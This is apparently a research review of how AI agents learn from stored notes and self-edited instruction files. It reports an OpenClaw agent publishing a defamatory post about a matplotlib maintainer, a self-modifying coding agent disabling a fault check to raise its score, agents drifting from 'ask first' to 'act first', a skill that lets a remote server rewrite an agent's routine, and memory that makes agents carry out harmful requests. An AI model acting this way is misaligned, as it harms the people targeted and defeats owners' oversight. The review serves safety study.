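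ReasoningBank is the most revealing case because it gives the agent only condensed lessons. Removing the lessons lowered the success rate on all four WebArena sites tested, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols made little difference and sometimes slightly improved the agent's performance. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than the advice. One possible source is ReasoningBank's instruction to consider before each action whether any stored lesson applies, since stopping to think may help the agent whatever the lesson is. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* raised the same doubt, because its prompt sometimes helped even when the memory was empty.

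Zhao and colleagues suggest three reasons why agents neglect condensed lessons. The lessons are often too vague to guide a particular action. Models give more weight to what is immediately in front of them, such as the current web page, than to retrieved text. And on some tasks, mainly those that test knowledge, the model's existing knowledge is enough.

If an agent's success rate doesn't change when a lesson is damaged, that suggests the agent ignored the lesson but doesn't quite prove it. The damage could make the agent win some tasks and lose others, but these wins and losses would have to cancel out repeatedly, across many models and tasks, to explain the results.

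The two studies tested different kinds of bad lesson, which may explain why agents ignored the lessons in one and were hurt by them in the other. An agent can easily disregard a row of symbols or a tip about another subject, but the haversine note was on topic and specific enough to carry out, and it had apparently worked before. Plausible notes like this are more likely to do harm in a lesson store than the vague or garbled ones used in experiments.

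A result that Ye and colleagues report only in their supplementary tables also supports the preference for raw trajectories. On SCUBA, they tested Synapse, which shows the agent whole trajectories from earlier tasks as examples. It succeeded on 33.2% of tasks, compared with 31.1% for ReasoningBank, 28.0% for Agent Workflow Memory and 29.7% with no memory. The lead over ReasoningBank is only about six of 267 tasks, so this is weak evidence, but it fits *ExpeL*'s results on household tasks, where examples alone helped more than rules alone.

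### Anthropic's results with newer models

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) is more optimistic. It says memory is difficult because an agent must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next, and its experiments suggest that newer models are better at this. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives many of the results.

In one experiment, models answered questions about a database and could learn rules from their wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down unchecked guesses. Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole process, and its memory file held verified rules, earlier answers and warnings about traps. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 then gained substantially from their memories.

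The other main test was the video game *Pokémon Red*, in which the player wins eight badges on the way to the end. Over 10,000 steps, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 recorded every battle, item and conversation in 413 files. Many of the files soon went out of date, and the model spent more and more of its effort searching them. It won one badge. Claude Fable 5 saved only plans, strategies and rules it had tested, and won four. 杨 counts nine files for Fable 5, while Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, counts ten. Opus 5.5, which also kept its memory short and up to date, finished the game.

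The better players kept fewer notes, but other differences between the models could explain why they played better. Fable 5 came more than a year after Sonnet 3.7, and it can also read the screen better, plan further ahead and detect when it is stuck. A fairer test would be to give Fable 5 the 413 files, or to run each model with and without its memory.

Memory helped less when the model was told to record only failures. According to 杨, Anthropic concluded that letting models decide what to save works better than a rigid rule set by people. ReasoningBank's results support the narrower point about failures, because its agent did best when it learned from successes as well. A record of failures alone leaves out the methods that worked, which are often the most useful part.

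PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of the same research, also describes a test on 25 questions about company documents. Opus 5 met 53% of the scoring criteria with a search tool alone and 61% when it also had a wiki, a set of linked pages that a model had written from the documents. On another task, where finding a single document was usually enough, the wiki brought no clear benefit, and building and maintaining it took extra computation. According to the summary, Anthropic's experiments differ in model, data and scoring, so the results can't be combined into one ranking of memory methods.

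### Why stronger models gain more in one study and less in another

Anthropic reports that newer models get more out of memory, while Ye and colleagues found that the benefit shrank as web agents improved. Both can be true. GPT-5-mini can already use an online shop or a forum, so a note about checking filters adds little. But even a very capable model can't work out in advance how a particular database labels its columns, or where the exits are in a building it hasn't visited. An agent has to discover these things, and a better model will discover and record them more reliably. Memory should therefore help most with facts and rules that the model can't work out at first sight.

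The models also had different amounts of freedom. ReasoningBank's note-writer had to follow a fixed format. Claude could decide what to store, check a guess against later experience, and rewrite or delete its files. GPT-5-mini might have done better with the same freedom, although the file-based system Ye and colleagues tested offered much of that freedom and didn't help.

Finally, Anthropic was testing its own models and a kind of memory that it sells. That is no reason to reject its results, but none of the accounts reports repeated runs or shuffled tasks. ReasoningBank's gain was hard to find under those checks.

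### Puzzles that come back

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) introduces a benchmark where a good memory should clearly help. It uses ARC puzzles, in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another and the player has to infer the rule from examples. An agent sees each of 25 puzzles eight times, with a gap between appearances. The puzzle returns with the same rule and a new grid, so the agent can reuse the rule but not its old answer. The agent also sees a label that identifies the puzzle.

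Each example the agent requests costs 1 point, and so does each wrong answer. It can make up to eight of each. If it never finds the answer, it pays the full 16. Let U be the average share of the 16 points that an agent spends, and U₀ the share it spends when the researchers wipe its memory before every puzzle. Then the share that memory saves is

S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

If an agent uses 40% of its budget without memory and 30% with it, S is 25%. After the 200 puzzles, the researchers froze the memory and measured S on new grids for the 25 familiar puzzles, then on 100 puzzles the agent had not seen before.

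The table shows selected results for GLM-5.3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Model and what it kept | Saved on familiar puzzles | Saved on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM, examples only, replayed automatically | 44% | −2% |
| GLM, its own notes | 25% | 0% |
| GLM, its own notes, with expert guidance | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen, its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Qwen, notes by GLM, with guidance for both | 34% | nothing measurable |
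| Qwen, retrained weights | 57% | 29% |

The 7% is within the range of chance. The 25% is an average over three runs, but the paper's main table lists 12% for the same setup, which again shows how much such results vary.

An agent that wrote its own notes saved less than a simple program that stored the examples and showed them again. GLM wrote down the rule for every puzzle. But the surrounding software chose six notes to show without information about which puzzle was coming, so it showed GLM the right rule on only 40 of the 154 times a puzzle came back. GPT-6 Luna, running in the same software, never marked a note for use in later sessions, so the software kept none of its notes.

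*Continual-ARC* reports that a different agent program, hermes-agent, loaded its stored skills every time it returned to a puzzle, but their advice was too general to affect how much the agent spent. A commentary, *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), adds that on 46 returns the agent did receive notes naming the puzzle, but it solved only 52% of those, compared with 81% of the other 129. The puzzles with notes may have been harder.

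The expert guidance made a large difference. The agent was to write a small program for each puzzle, check it against the examples, save it under the puzzle's label and run it when the puzzle returned. With this guidance, GPT-6 Luna saved between 62% and 72% in three agent programs. Telling the agent only to save anything useful achieved much less.

This does not necessarily conflict with Anthropic's advice to let the model decide what to keep, because the two instructions were very different. Recording only failures discards useful information, while saving a tested program keeps exactly what the agent will need in a form it can run without interpretation. GPT-4o's saved program for the Game of 24 worked the same way. A program also avoids the problem that Zhao and colleagues found with condensed advice, because the agent benefits from running it even if the model would not have followed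 the same idea in words.

Puzzles suit this approach unusually well because every rule is a short program that can be checked against the examples, which is true of few office tasks. Lenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to other fields, and that most of their runs used relatively small models on the easiest of three puzzle sets.

### When the facts change

Rules in *Continual-ARC* never change, so an old note is as useful as a new one. In other settings, notes go out of date. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a 2026 test called TEPA that reversed the facts an agent had learned. After the reversal, an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.210, while an agent with no memory scored 0.309.

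An agent that kept only the latest entry on each subject also scored 0.210. That policy removes an outdated entry only after the agent has written a newer one, which may be why it didn't help. Anthropic's dreaming follows a similar rule when two entries contradict each other, and that rule also leaves outdated entries in place when no other entry contradicts them.

A rough calculation shows how quickly this can matter. Suppose a note improves the chance of success by g while it is true and lowers it by h once it is false, and that it has a probability d of becoming false between one task and the next. After n tasks it is still true with probability (1 − d)^n, so on average it helps only while

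(1 − d)^n > h / (g + h)

Suppose a note has a 2% chance of becoming false with each task. If a false note does as much harm as a true one does good, keeping the note does more harm than good, on average, after 34 tasks. If a false note does twice as much harm, that happens after 20. An agent that can check a note with little effort before relying on it avoids most of this harm.

Checking notes against the original record can also correct a note that was wrong from the start. In *Pokémon Red*, Claude recorded a building's position incorrectly and kept falling into the same trap as a result. During dreaming, it compared its notes with the game log and corrected the mistake, and it then got through. This is a good reason to keep raw trajectories even if the agent normally reads only the condensed lessons. However, the check would not have helped if the building had moved after the log was recorded.

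The tools around an agent change too. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* adds tools, skills and specialist helper agents in stages and retests the main agent on earlier tasks. The lowest score for retaining earlier abilities was −34.7%, after new helper agents had joined. The weights hadn't changed and this test carried no notes forward, so the larger choice of helpers was enough to cause the loss. Keeping notes from one stage to the next helped inconsistently.

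### Do the gains compound?

The lessons an agent stores might help only with the tasks they apply to. Or they might also make the agent better at learning, so that it writes better lessons, learns faster from those, and so on.

Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and each batch of lessons prevents a quarter of the remaining failures. The failure rate falls to 30%, then 22.5%, then about 17%, and progress slows. If the gains compound, each batch prevents a larger share of the remaining failures, say 25%, then 35%, then 45%. The failure rate then falls to 30%, 19.5% and about 11%. The failure rate falls in both cases, so a falling rate alone isn't evidence of compounding.

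The new puzzles in *Continual-ARC* come closest to a direct test. They use the same building blocks as the familiar ones, such as operations on shapes and colours, so an agent whose notes had made it a better learner should have needed fewer examples or guesses to solve them. None of the agents that relied on notes needed measurably fewer, even though their stores grew. That includes agents with a tested program for almost every puzzle they had seen.

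Retraining did carry over to new puzzles. The researchers adjusted Qwen's weights during the 200 puzzles to imitate GLM, and it then saved 29% on new puzzles. Part of this gain came from learning to use the tools. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles within the agent software and 31 in a simpler set-up without it, so it had trouble just using the tools. After training it solved 47 to 52, which better tool use alone can't explain. But Qwen was copying a stronger model, so this is teaching rather than self-improvement. The gain also levelled off, at 40% after training on 50 puzzles and 39% after 100.

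Errors do seem to build on each other. The haversine formula spread because each use could produce another note recommending it, and advice about APIs became more common as the agent worked through its tasks. Lenton and colleagues cite another experiment, on ARC-style puzzles, in which a memory that the model kept rewriting helped its performance at first and then made it worse.

Each new Claude model manages its memory better than the last, but those improvements came with new weights that Anthropic trained. A model's notes from one game of *Pokémon Red* did not produce the next model, so these results don't show compounding. Dreaming can improve a store, but the same frozen model does the dreaming each time. To test whether a store makes an agent better at improving its store, researchers could have two copies of a model write lessons about the same new trajectories, one with the old lessons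 in its context and one without, and then give each set of new lessons to a fresh agent.

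## When the agent edits its own instructions

In Reflexion and most systems that followed it, the agent updates its notes but not its instructions, which a person wrote. Some agents can now edit their instructions too. A sentence an agent wrote after one task may then appear alongside its owner's rules in every later session, often with nothing in the text to show who wrote what.

### How a note becomes a command

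A language model receives its instructions, its notes and the user's request as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to prioritize some parts, especially the system prompt, the opening text that sets out how the model should behave. But the model has little besides position and wording to tell a rule from a note. If a program copies a note worded like a rule into the system prompt, the model will probably treat it as a rule.

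Agents can also add a stranger's instructions to their own. OpenClaw, an open-source program, runs an agent continuously on its owner's computer and connects it to messaging apps. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes how such agents join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agent installs a skill, which is a set of instructions for a particular activity. These instructions include adding a paragraph to the agent's own HEARTBEAT.md, a checklist it rereads at regular intervals. From then on, the agent fetches a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carries out the steps in it. The paper explains this behavior as "what language models do with text in their context window". That one edit lets whoever runs the server change the agent's routine at any time.

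The notation used earlier for an agent's choice of action, a ~ π_θ(a | I, o, m), treats the instructions I as fixed. For an agent that edits them, they change from one session s to the next:

I_{s+1} = E_θ(I_s, τ_s)

Here τ_s is the record of the session and E_θ is the edit the model makes, if any. The weights θ still don't change. But the agent reads its current instructions while deciding how to rewrite them, so an instruction to hold strong opinions can influence what it adds next.

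Suppose Elena is in a hurry and tells her agent to send a reply to a caterer without showing her the draft. The table shows an invented but plausible series of rewrites of that remark, in the kinds of files that OpenClaw agents have.

| What the agent writes | Where it goes | When the agent reads it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Elena told me to send today's reply to the caterer without showing her the draft." | Daily notes | In new sessions for two days, then only if it searches | One message |
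| "Elena doesn't need to see drafts of routine replies." | A log of lessons | When it consults the log | Routine replies |
| "Always send replies without asking." | USER.md, a file of the user's preferences | Every session | All replies |
| "Act first. Don't wait for permission." | SOUL.md, a file describing the agent's character | Every session | Everything, including payments and deleted files |

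Each line is a loose summary of the one above it. The first rewrite drops the date and the caterer, the next drops the word "routine", and the last drops the restriction to replies. ReasoningBank's lessons carried over to new tasks because they left out details, but leaving out details is dangerous when the lesson is about permission.

The third line follows OpenClaw's documented format. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* requires preferences to be written as commands, beginning with words such as "Always", "Never" or "Prefer", rather than as observations about what the user once said. According to the document, models stop applying a preference after a few turns if it is just somewhere in the context, and follow it better when it appears as a directive near the question. This is a sensible remedy for agents that ignore their lessons, but it also turns a user's remark into an order.

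*Memory architecture* describes giving each preference a date and a status that shows whether it still applies. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, a later document, leaves both out to save space and keeps the history in the daily notes. The agent therefore reads the instruction in every session without seeing how old it is or what prompted it.

OpenClaw's *Memory overview* recommends that any note affecting what the agent may do include when it applies, when it expires and who it came from. Elena's remark would then become "Elena approved sending the 3 June reply to the caterer unseen; ask as usual for others." This is good advice, but the agent has to follow it every time it writes or condenses a note.

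### Instruction files, memories and character files

People write standing instructions for coding agents in files such as AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code. WordPress's *Agents and Skills* describes a setup in which an agent loads the main AGENTS.md in every session, a directory's own AGENTS.md when it works on files there, and a skill when the task matches the skill's description. The CLAUDE.md files only point to AGENTS.md. WordPress splits the instructions this way to keep the context short, but it also limits the damage from a bad rule, since a mistake in one directory's file doesn't affect work elsewhere.

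Some projects want lessons from agents' mistakes recorded in these shared files. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Skill Improvement Mandate* treats a wrong statement about a project as a failure of the skill file, to be fixed by updating the file for future agents. It excludes one-off notes and things any developer knows. One example rule is to keep a website-building setting at "warn", because links to outside sites that require a login would otherwise stop the build. The rule includes its reason, so a later reader can tell when it no longer applies.

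Agents also write their own memories, which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep in separate folders from the owner's instructions. An owner can therefore delete everything the agent has written without losing their own rules. The *Memory overview* describes an OpenClaw import tool that copies Claude Code's memory files but not its project instructions. The separation helps the owner more than the model, which may still read both kinds of text in the same context.

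OpenClaw gives the agent more control. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) sorts OpenClaw's lasting files into three groups: identity, which includes SOUL.md and AGENTS.md; knowledge, in MEMORY.md; and capability, in the skills. OpenClaw advises users to put operating rules in AGENTS.md and voice, stance and style in SOUL.md, and it loads both files into the system prompt.

OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* invites the agent to rewrite its character file ("This file is yours to evolve") and asks it to tell the user about any change.

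The rules for AGENTS.md contradict each other. *Memory architecture* lists instruction files as "Human only", but the *AGENTS.md template* directs an agent that has learned a lesson to update AGENTS.md or the relevant skill. The agent reads the template in its sessions, so it is more likely to follow the template, which would mix its own lessons with its owner's rules.

OpenClaw's *self improving agent*, a skill that users can install, has the agent log corrections and better methods and count how often each recurs. The agent then adds workflow improvements to AGENTS.md and "behavioral patterns" to SOUL.md.

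OpenClaw separates sources more carefully for MEMORY.md and USER.md. A database labels each memory as coming from the owner, the agent, an untrusted source or the system, and the model can't change a label by attributing a sentence to the owner. A scheduled process, which OpenClaw also calls dreaming, moves selected notes into the long-term files but never untrusted ones.

There are at least three weaknesses in this arrangement:

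- The *AGENTS.md template* allows the agent to edit MEMORY.md freely in private sessions with its owner, which goes around the scheduled process.
- If the owner asks for a summary of a web page, the summary gets the owner's level of trust, because the program doesn't track where text came from within a single turn. *Memory architecture* acknowledges this and leaves it for later work.
- The process favours notes that the agent recalls often, on the theory that they keep being useful. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, the agent often recalled the haversine formula for travel times, and it was a poor method.

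### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) recounts that Shambaugh had closed the agent's proposal for a minor performance improvement. The agent replied with a link to the post, which accused him of prejudice. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the agent later apologised.

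In his Shamblog post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh examined the account's public activity. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting on its own at the time, though it doesn't rule out an instruction from its operator.

The operator then came forward anonymously. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a copy of a later post by Shambaugh, contains the operator's account and the agent's full SOUL.md. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched it between models from several companies. The operator had told it to write blog posts frequently. When it reported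 a comment on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but it stands between two denials, so the word "not" is probably missing. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports the line as a denial. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and hasn't explained why.

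The table compares lines from the agent's SOUL.md with OpenClaw's default file. The default lines come from versions published later in 2026, so the wording in February may have been different.

| OpenClaw's default | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|
| "You're becoming someone." | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
| "Have opinions." | "Have strong opinions." |
| "Be resourceful before asking." | "Always figure it out first." |
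| "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." | No equivalent |
| No equivalent | "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." |
| No equivalent | "Always support the USA 1st ammendment and right of free speech." |
| "This file is yours to evolve." | The same |

The line about asking first in a version from OpenClaw may matter as much as the additions. MJ Rathbun's file had only a short list of limits that ruled out being an "asshole" and leaking private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game."

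Nobody has established who wrote which lines. A Hacker News post quotes the operator as saying they did not know which version of the model introduced or changed "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The operator assumed that the file had drifted after they connected the agent to Moltbook. Shambaugh found evidence of both human and machine authorship. The misspelled lines about the "God" and the "ammendment" sound like a person's writing, while many others resemble a model's. The misspelling is in the free speech rule, which suggests that a person wrote that line, contrary to the operator's explanation. Shambaugh also notes that the operator has an incentive to play down their part.

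The file's instruction to report changes doesn't establish whether the agent rewrote its character either. If it did, it may have failed to tell the operator, or the operator may have missed or forgotten the message. The agent was no clearer in a post about its own configuration: "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had been posing as an agent. If the agent acted without direction, he thought the operator had most likely written some of the combative lines and the agent had added or edited others. He had asked for the history of SOUL.md before the operator came forward, but he had only public activity and two copies of the finished text to base his estimates on. More evidence may have existed on the operator's machine.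 *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) finds that OpenClaw leaves distinct traces of an agent's identity, knowledge, communications and actions.

How much the file contributed is also uncertain. The attack fits the file's tone, and Shambaugh finds the connection easy to see. But the model is unknown, and there is no comparison with how the same model would have reacted to the rejection using the default file. One commenter on Hacker News argued that the agent's real failure was misjudging why Shambaugh had rejected its code. Both explanations could be true. The safety of "If you're right, you're right!" depends on how well the agent can tell when it is right, and models are often poor judges of their own work.

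### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent's behaviour also depends on the program around the model, which decides what the model sees and which tools it can use. In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits this program while the model's weights stay frozen. It starts with one simple agent and repeats four steps:

1. Select an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that score well and have produced few descendants.
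2. Have a model examine the agent's failures on a programming benchmark and propose an improvement.
3. Let the agent make that change to its own code.
4. Test the new version, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best version of the agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20.0% for the first version. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had given itself a way to view part of a file instead of all of it, a more precise editing tool, and a procedure for writing several solutions and choosing between them. Some of the gain probably came from the extra attempts this procedure allowed at each task, a complication that also affected the original Reflexion scores. In a separate experiment, one version raised its score by disabling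 the check for a fault instead of fixing the fault.

The archive is useful because a change that lowers the score at first may lead to a better version later. When the researchers kept only the latest version, the agent improved much less.

A model can ignore a written lesson, but it can't ignore code. If an agent rewrites its editing tool, every later edit goes through the new tool. *Your Agent, Their Asset* notes that OpenClaw's skills are similar, since they can contain scripts that run directly on the owner's computer without the model inspecting them. This makes useful code more dependable than useful advice, but it also makes bad code harder for the model to resist.

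### Can people read what an agent has learned?

A common reply to these worries is that people can read an agent's notes but not its weights. *Reflexion* argued in 2023 that an agent that learns in words might be easier to understand and diagnose than reinforcement learning policies, which people had struggled to interpret. The paper proposed monitoring an agent's reflections when it uses tools that are too complicated for people to follow.

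There is good evidence for the claim about diagnosis. Ye and colleagues traced the haversine formula from note to note by reading them, which they couldn't have done if the agent had learned the habit through training. Dixit and colleagues found a game in which every reflection was about the wrong object. Shambaugh could at least compare the agent's file with the default. In all three cases, though, people read the text after something had gone wrong and knew what to look for.

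Reviewing edits in advance takes much more work. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), from Bau Lab at Northeastern University, logged three agents for 22 days. They made 707 edits to text files in 335 sessions, or about 32 edits a day. A person spending two minutes on each edit would need more than an hour a day to check them all. But only 71 of the edits, about three a day, were to MEMORY.md. Reviewing only the files that an agent loads in every session is therefore practical, at least for a few agents.

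A reviewer also has to predict what a line will do. Shambaugh was struck by how unremarkable MJ Rathbun's file was. It contained none of the role-playing tricks or strange strings of characters people use to get around a model's safety training. Someone who saw "Don't stand down" before the attack might have taken it for harmless encouragement to a timid coding assistant. In the notation above, a reviewer can read the instructions I and the memory m, but can't read θ, which determines how the model responds to them.

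Vague notes are harder still. "Be more careful with edge cases" gives a monitor no more information than it gives the agent.

Monitoring the notes also works only if the agent acts on them, and the mug example and the study by Zhao and colleagues both cast doubt on that. A monitor may flag a line the agent ignores, or count a cautious line as a safeguard when it has no effect.

The best way to find out what a line in the instructions does is to remove it and rerun the agent on the same situations, several times each because results vary by chance. This applies the no-memory baseline to a single rule. Because it takes many runs, an owner could reserve it for changes to the few files that the agent always reads.

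### Approval, version history, locked files and rollback

If a human must approve changes, an agent can propose edits to its instructions but can't apply them itself. AGENTS.md usually sits in a project's code repository, so edits to it can go through the same review as any other code. Anthropic's dreaming also allows for review, although developers can skip it. Requiring approval doesn't work if the person doesn't want to be asked. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to respond without asking, and no file format could have prevented that.

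A rule to ask for approval is also only text. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* required the agent to ask before sending emails or publishing anything. The later template requires this only for public actions the user didn't request, so an agent whose owner had told it to blog frequently could treat almost any post as requested. The *Memory overview* warns that memory "does not enforce policy" and directs users to approval settings and sandboxing (limits on what the agent's tools can reach), which the program applies regardless of what the model has read.

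OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* recommends using git for version history, and the program sets it up automatically in new workspaces if git is installed. Regularly saved versions of MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md would have shown roughly when "Don't stand down" appeared, but they might not have shown who added it. The *AGENTS.md template* lets an agent save and upload its own changes without asking, and if the agent and its owner use the same git identity, their edits look alike.

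OpenClaw's separate record of where memories came from has a similar gap. It keeps only the latest tracked write to each file, so when the program excludes a file as untrusted, the session it identifies may be later than the one that caused the problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive is more informative because it keeps each version with its parent, which helped the researchers trace how the agent had tampered with the measure used to score it.

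Rollback means restoring an earlier version. OpenClaw saves the old MEMORY.md whenever its scheduled process rewrites the file, and it rejects a rewrite that would lose more than a set share of the entries. A check like that should catch the kind of context collapse Zhang and colleagues saw, but it would miss a one-line edit that changes "ask first" to "don't ask".

Restoring a file also leaves other copies of a lesson in place. If Elena deletes "Act first" from SOUL.md but the log still contains the lesson about routine replies, the agent may promote that lesson again. And rollback can't undo what the agent has already done, such as publishing a post.

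Locking a file prevents the agent from changing it. The small project moo-agent, as described in *moo.agent.soul*, locks SOUL.md and has the agent add new rules and notes to a second file, which it can append to but not rewrite. This makes the agent's additions easy to see. However, the program merges both files when it loads them, so a new rule can still work against the owner's rules even though their wording hasn't changed.

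OpenClaw users can enforce a lock through sandboxing, by giving the agent's tools a separate workspace or read-only access to the real one. According to the *Memory overview*, the standard memory system in such a session skips the step that saves important notes before the program shortens a long conversation. Locking the whole workspace therefore stops some of the learning too, so locking only the instruction files would be a better compromise.

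There is little direct evidence of how well these controls work. OpenClaw's documentation explains its safeguards in detail but doesn't measure their effectiveness. It cites outside tests in which agents resisted planted memories better when they saved memories conservatively and retrieved them less automatically, which supports the general approach but not these particular mechanisms. Systems such as GEPA and *Memento-Skills* test a change before keeping it, but only for whether the agent completes its tasks. An instruction to skip asking for permission could easily pass that test, because an agent that never stops to ask may finish more tasks.

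### Rules about what a model writes to itself

Developers can also train a model to write better notes. Anthropic uses the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 in training. Under the constitution, the memories Claude writes to itself and the instructions it writes to other agents should be clear and respectful, and any relevant approvals should be easy to verify. A test for messages between agents is whether the people responsible would approve of them if they fully understood them. Claude should also not assume that any source of information is completely secure. Text that only Claude can write to is usually safer than text that others can edit, but that depends on how easily someone could tamper with it.

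Training puts these expectations into the weights, so an agent can't delete them by editing a file, but the model still has to apply them each time it writes. For Elena's agent, the requirement about approvals would make the biggest difference. A note that she approved one reply on 3 June lets her, or a later session of the agent, check what she agreed to. When the agent writes "Act first. Don't wait for permission." instead, it claims an authority she never gave and leaves no record to check that claim against.

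## How safety behaviour changes as lessons accumulate

An agent can become less safe even when nobody attacks it or edits its rules. In several experiments, agents that had learned only from ordinary work carried out harmful requests they had previously refused. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this misevolution, meaning harmful change in an agent's behaviour caused by its own self-improvement. They studied agents that change their weights, memory, tools or workflow. The experiments below concern agents that change their memory while their weights stay fixed.

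### A coding agent that refused less often

SE-Agent is a coding agent that summarises strategies from its past attempts and reads them in later tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on a set of real software bugs. They then asked it for harmful code using the RedCode-Gen benchmark and compared its responses with and without the strategies in its context.

Without the strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests and wrote harmful code for 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4% and wrote harmful code for 20.6%. The other 25% counted as neither, so the agent probably tried to comply with many of those requests but failed.

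This is a very large change for a few pages of advice about fixing bugs. But the comparison covers one model, and it doesn't show whether the change came from what the strategies recommended or from adding any long text about writing code.

### High ratings for the wrong action

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B handle 100 rounds of simulated customer service. The agent stored each exchange with the customer's rating, and every ten rounds the researchers tested it on ten separate queries. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when the share of unsafe replies jumped. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings, at the company's expense.

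The test used only ten queries, so each unsafe reply raises the unsafe rate by ten percentage points, and the results come from a single simulated run. The exact timing therefore means little, though the logs make the explanation plausible.

A larger test used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. For each case, the researchers wrote a history of past actions and ratings, gave it to seven models and asked them a new question. In one medical case, the user had been shot, but Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the pattern in the history it was given, reassuring the user and suggesting deep breathing.

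On average, 71.8% of the responses were unsafe with the histories, compared with none without them. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. The researchers designed the histories to be misleading, so the result shows how models respond to a biased record, not how often an agent would collect one by itself.

### Harmless lessons, harmful results

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested agents whose lessons all came from harmless tasks. Using Agent Workflow Memory, the agents saved procedures from 812 web tasks or 269 household tasks. The researchers then froze the memory and gave the agents dangerous tasks from three benchmarks:

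- BrowserART, with 100 harmful tasks for agents that use a web browser
- the web part of Agent-SafetyBench, with 657 cases
- SafeAgentBench, with 269 hazardous instructions in a simulated home

The table shows how often each agent acted unsafely before and after learning, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
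| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% → 23% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% → 53% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% → 76% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% → 73% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 77% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

All 21 rates rose, by an average of 12 points on BrowserART, 3 on Agent-SafetyBench and 8 on SafeAgentBench. Chance could explain some of the smaller increases, but it is very unlikely to explain why all 21 rates rose.

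Agents that used ReasoningBank to keep learning during the test showed a similar pattern, with rates that rose early and then stayed high. In a longer run of more than 800 tasks, Qwen3-32B's rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%, so at least in that case the damage was modest and didn't grow quickly.

Zhao and colleagues read cases where lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In one, the household agent had to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet. It retrieved three lessons about activating key components, finding and moving objects, and breaking a task into steps. The agent explained why each lesson was relevant, then planned to light the candle and shut it in the cabinet.

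Each of those lessons is good advice for most household tasks. But an agent that has been given only harmless tasks has never needed to refuse one, so its lessons cover only how to complete them.

Part of the increase came instead from lessons that mainly helped the agent write its plan in the right format, so it completed harmful tasks that it would previously have failed. This explained up to 17% of the cases examined on BrowserART and between 18% and 39% of those on SafeAgentBench, depending on the model. In these cases the agent had become more competent, but may have been no more willing to do harm. A low rate of harmful task completion before learning can therefore reflect a lack of skill rather than caution.

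### Is it the content of the lessons?

A longer prompt can change a model's behaviour regardless of its content. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra instructions of about the same length. Across the five models they tested, the average rate on BrowserART was 41% before learning, 53% with ReasoningBank's lessons and 43% with the extra instructions. On SafeAgentBench the averages were 23%, 30% and 23%, in the same order.

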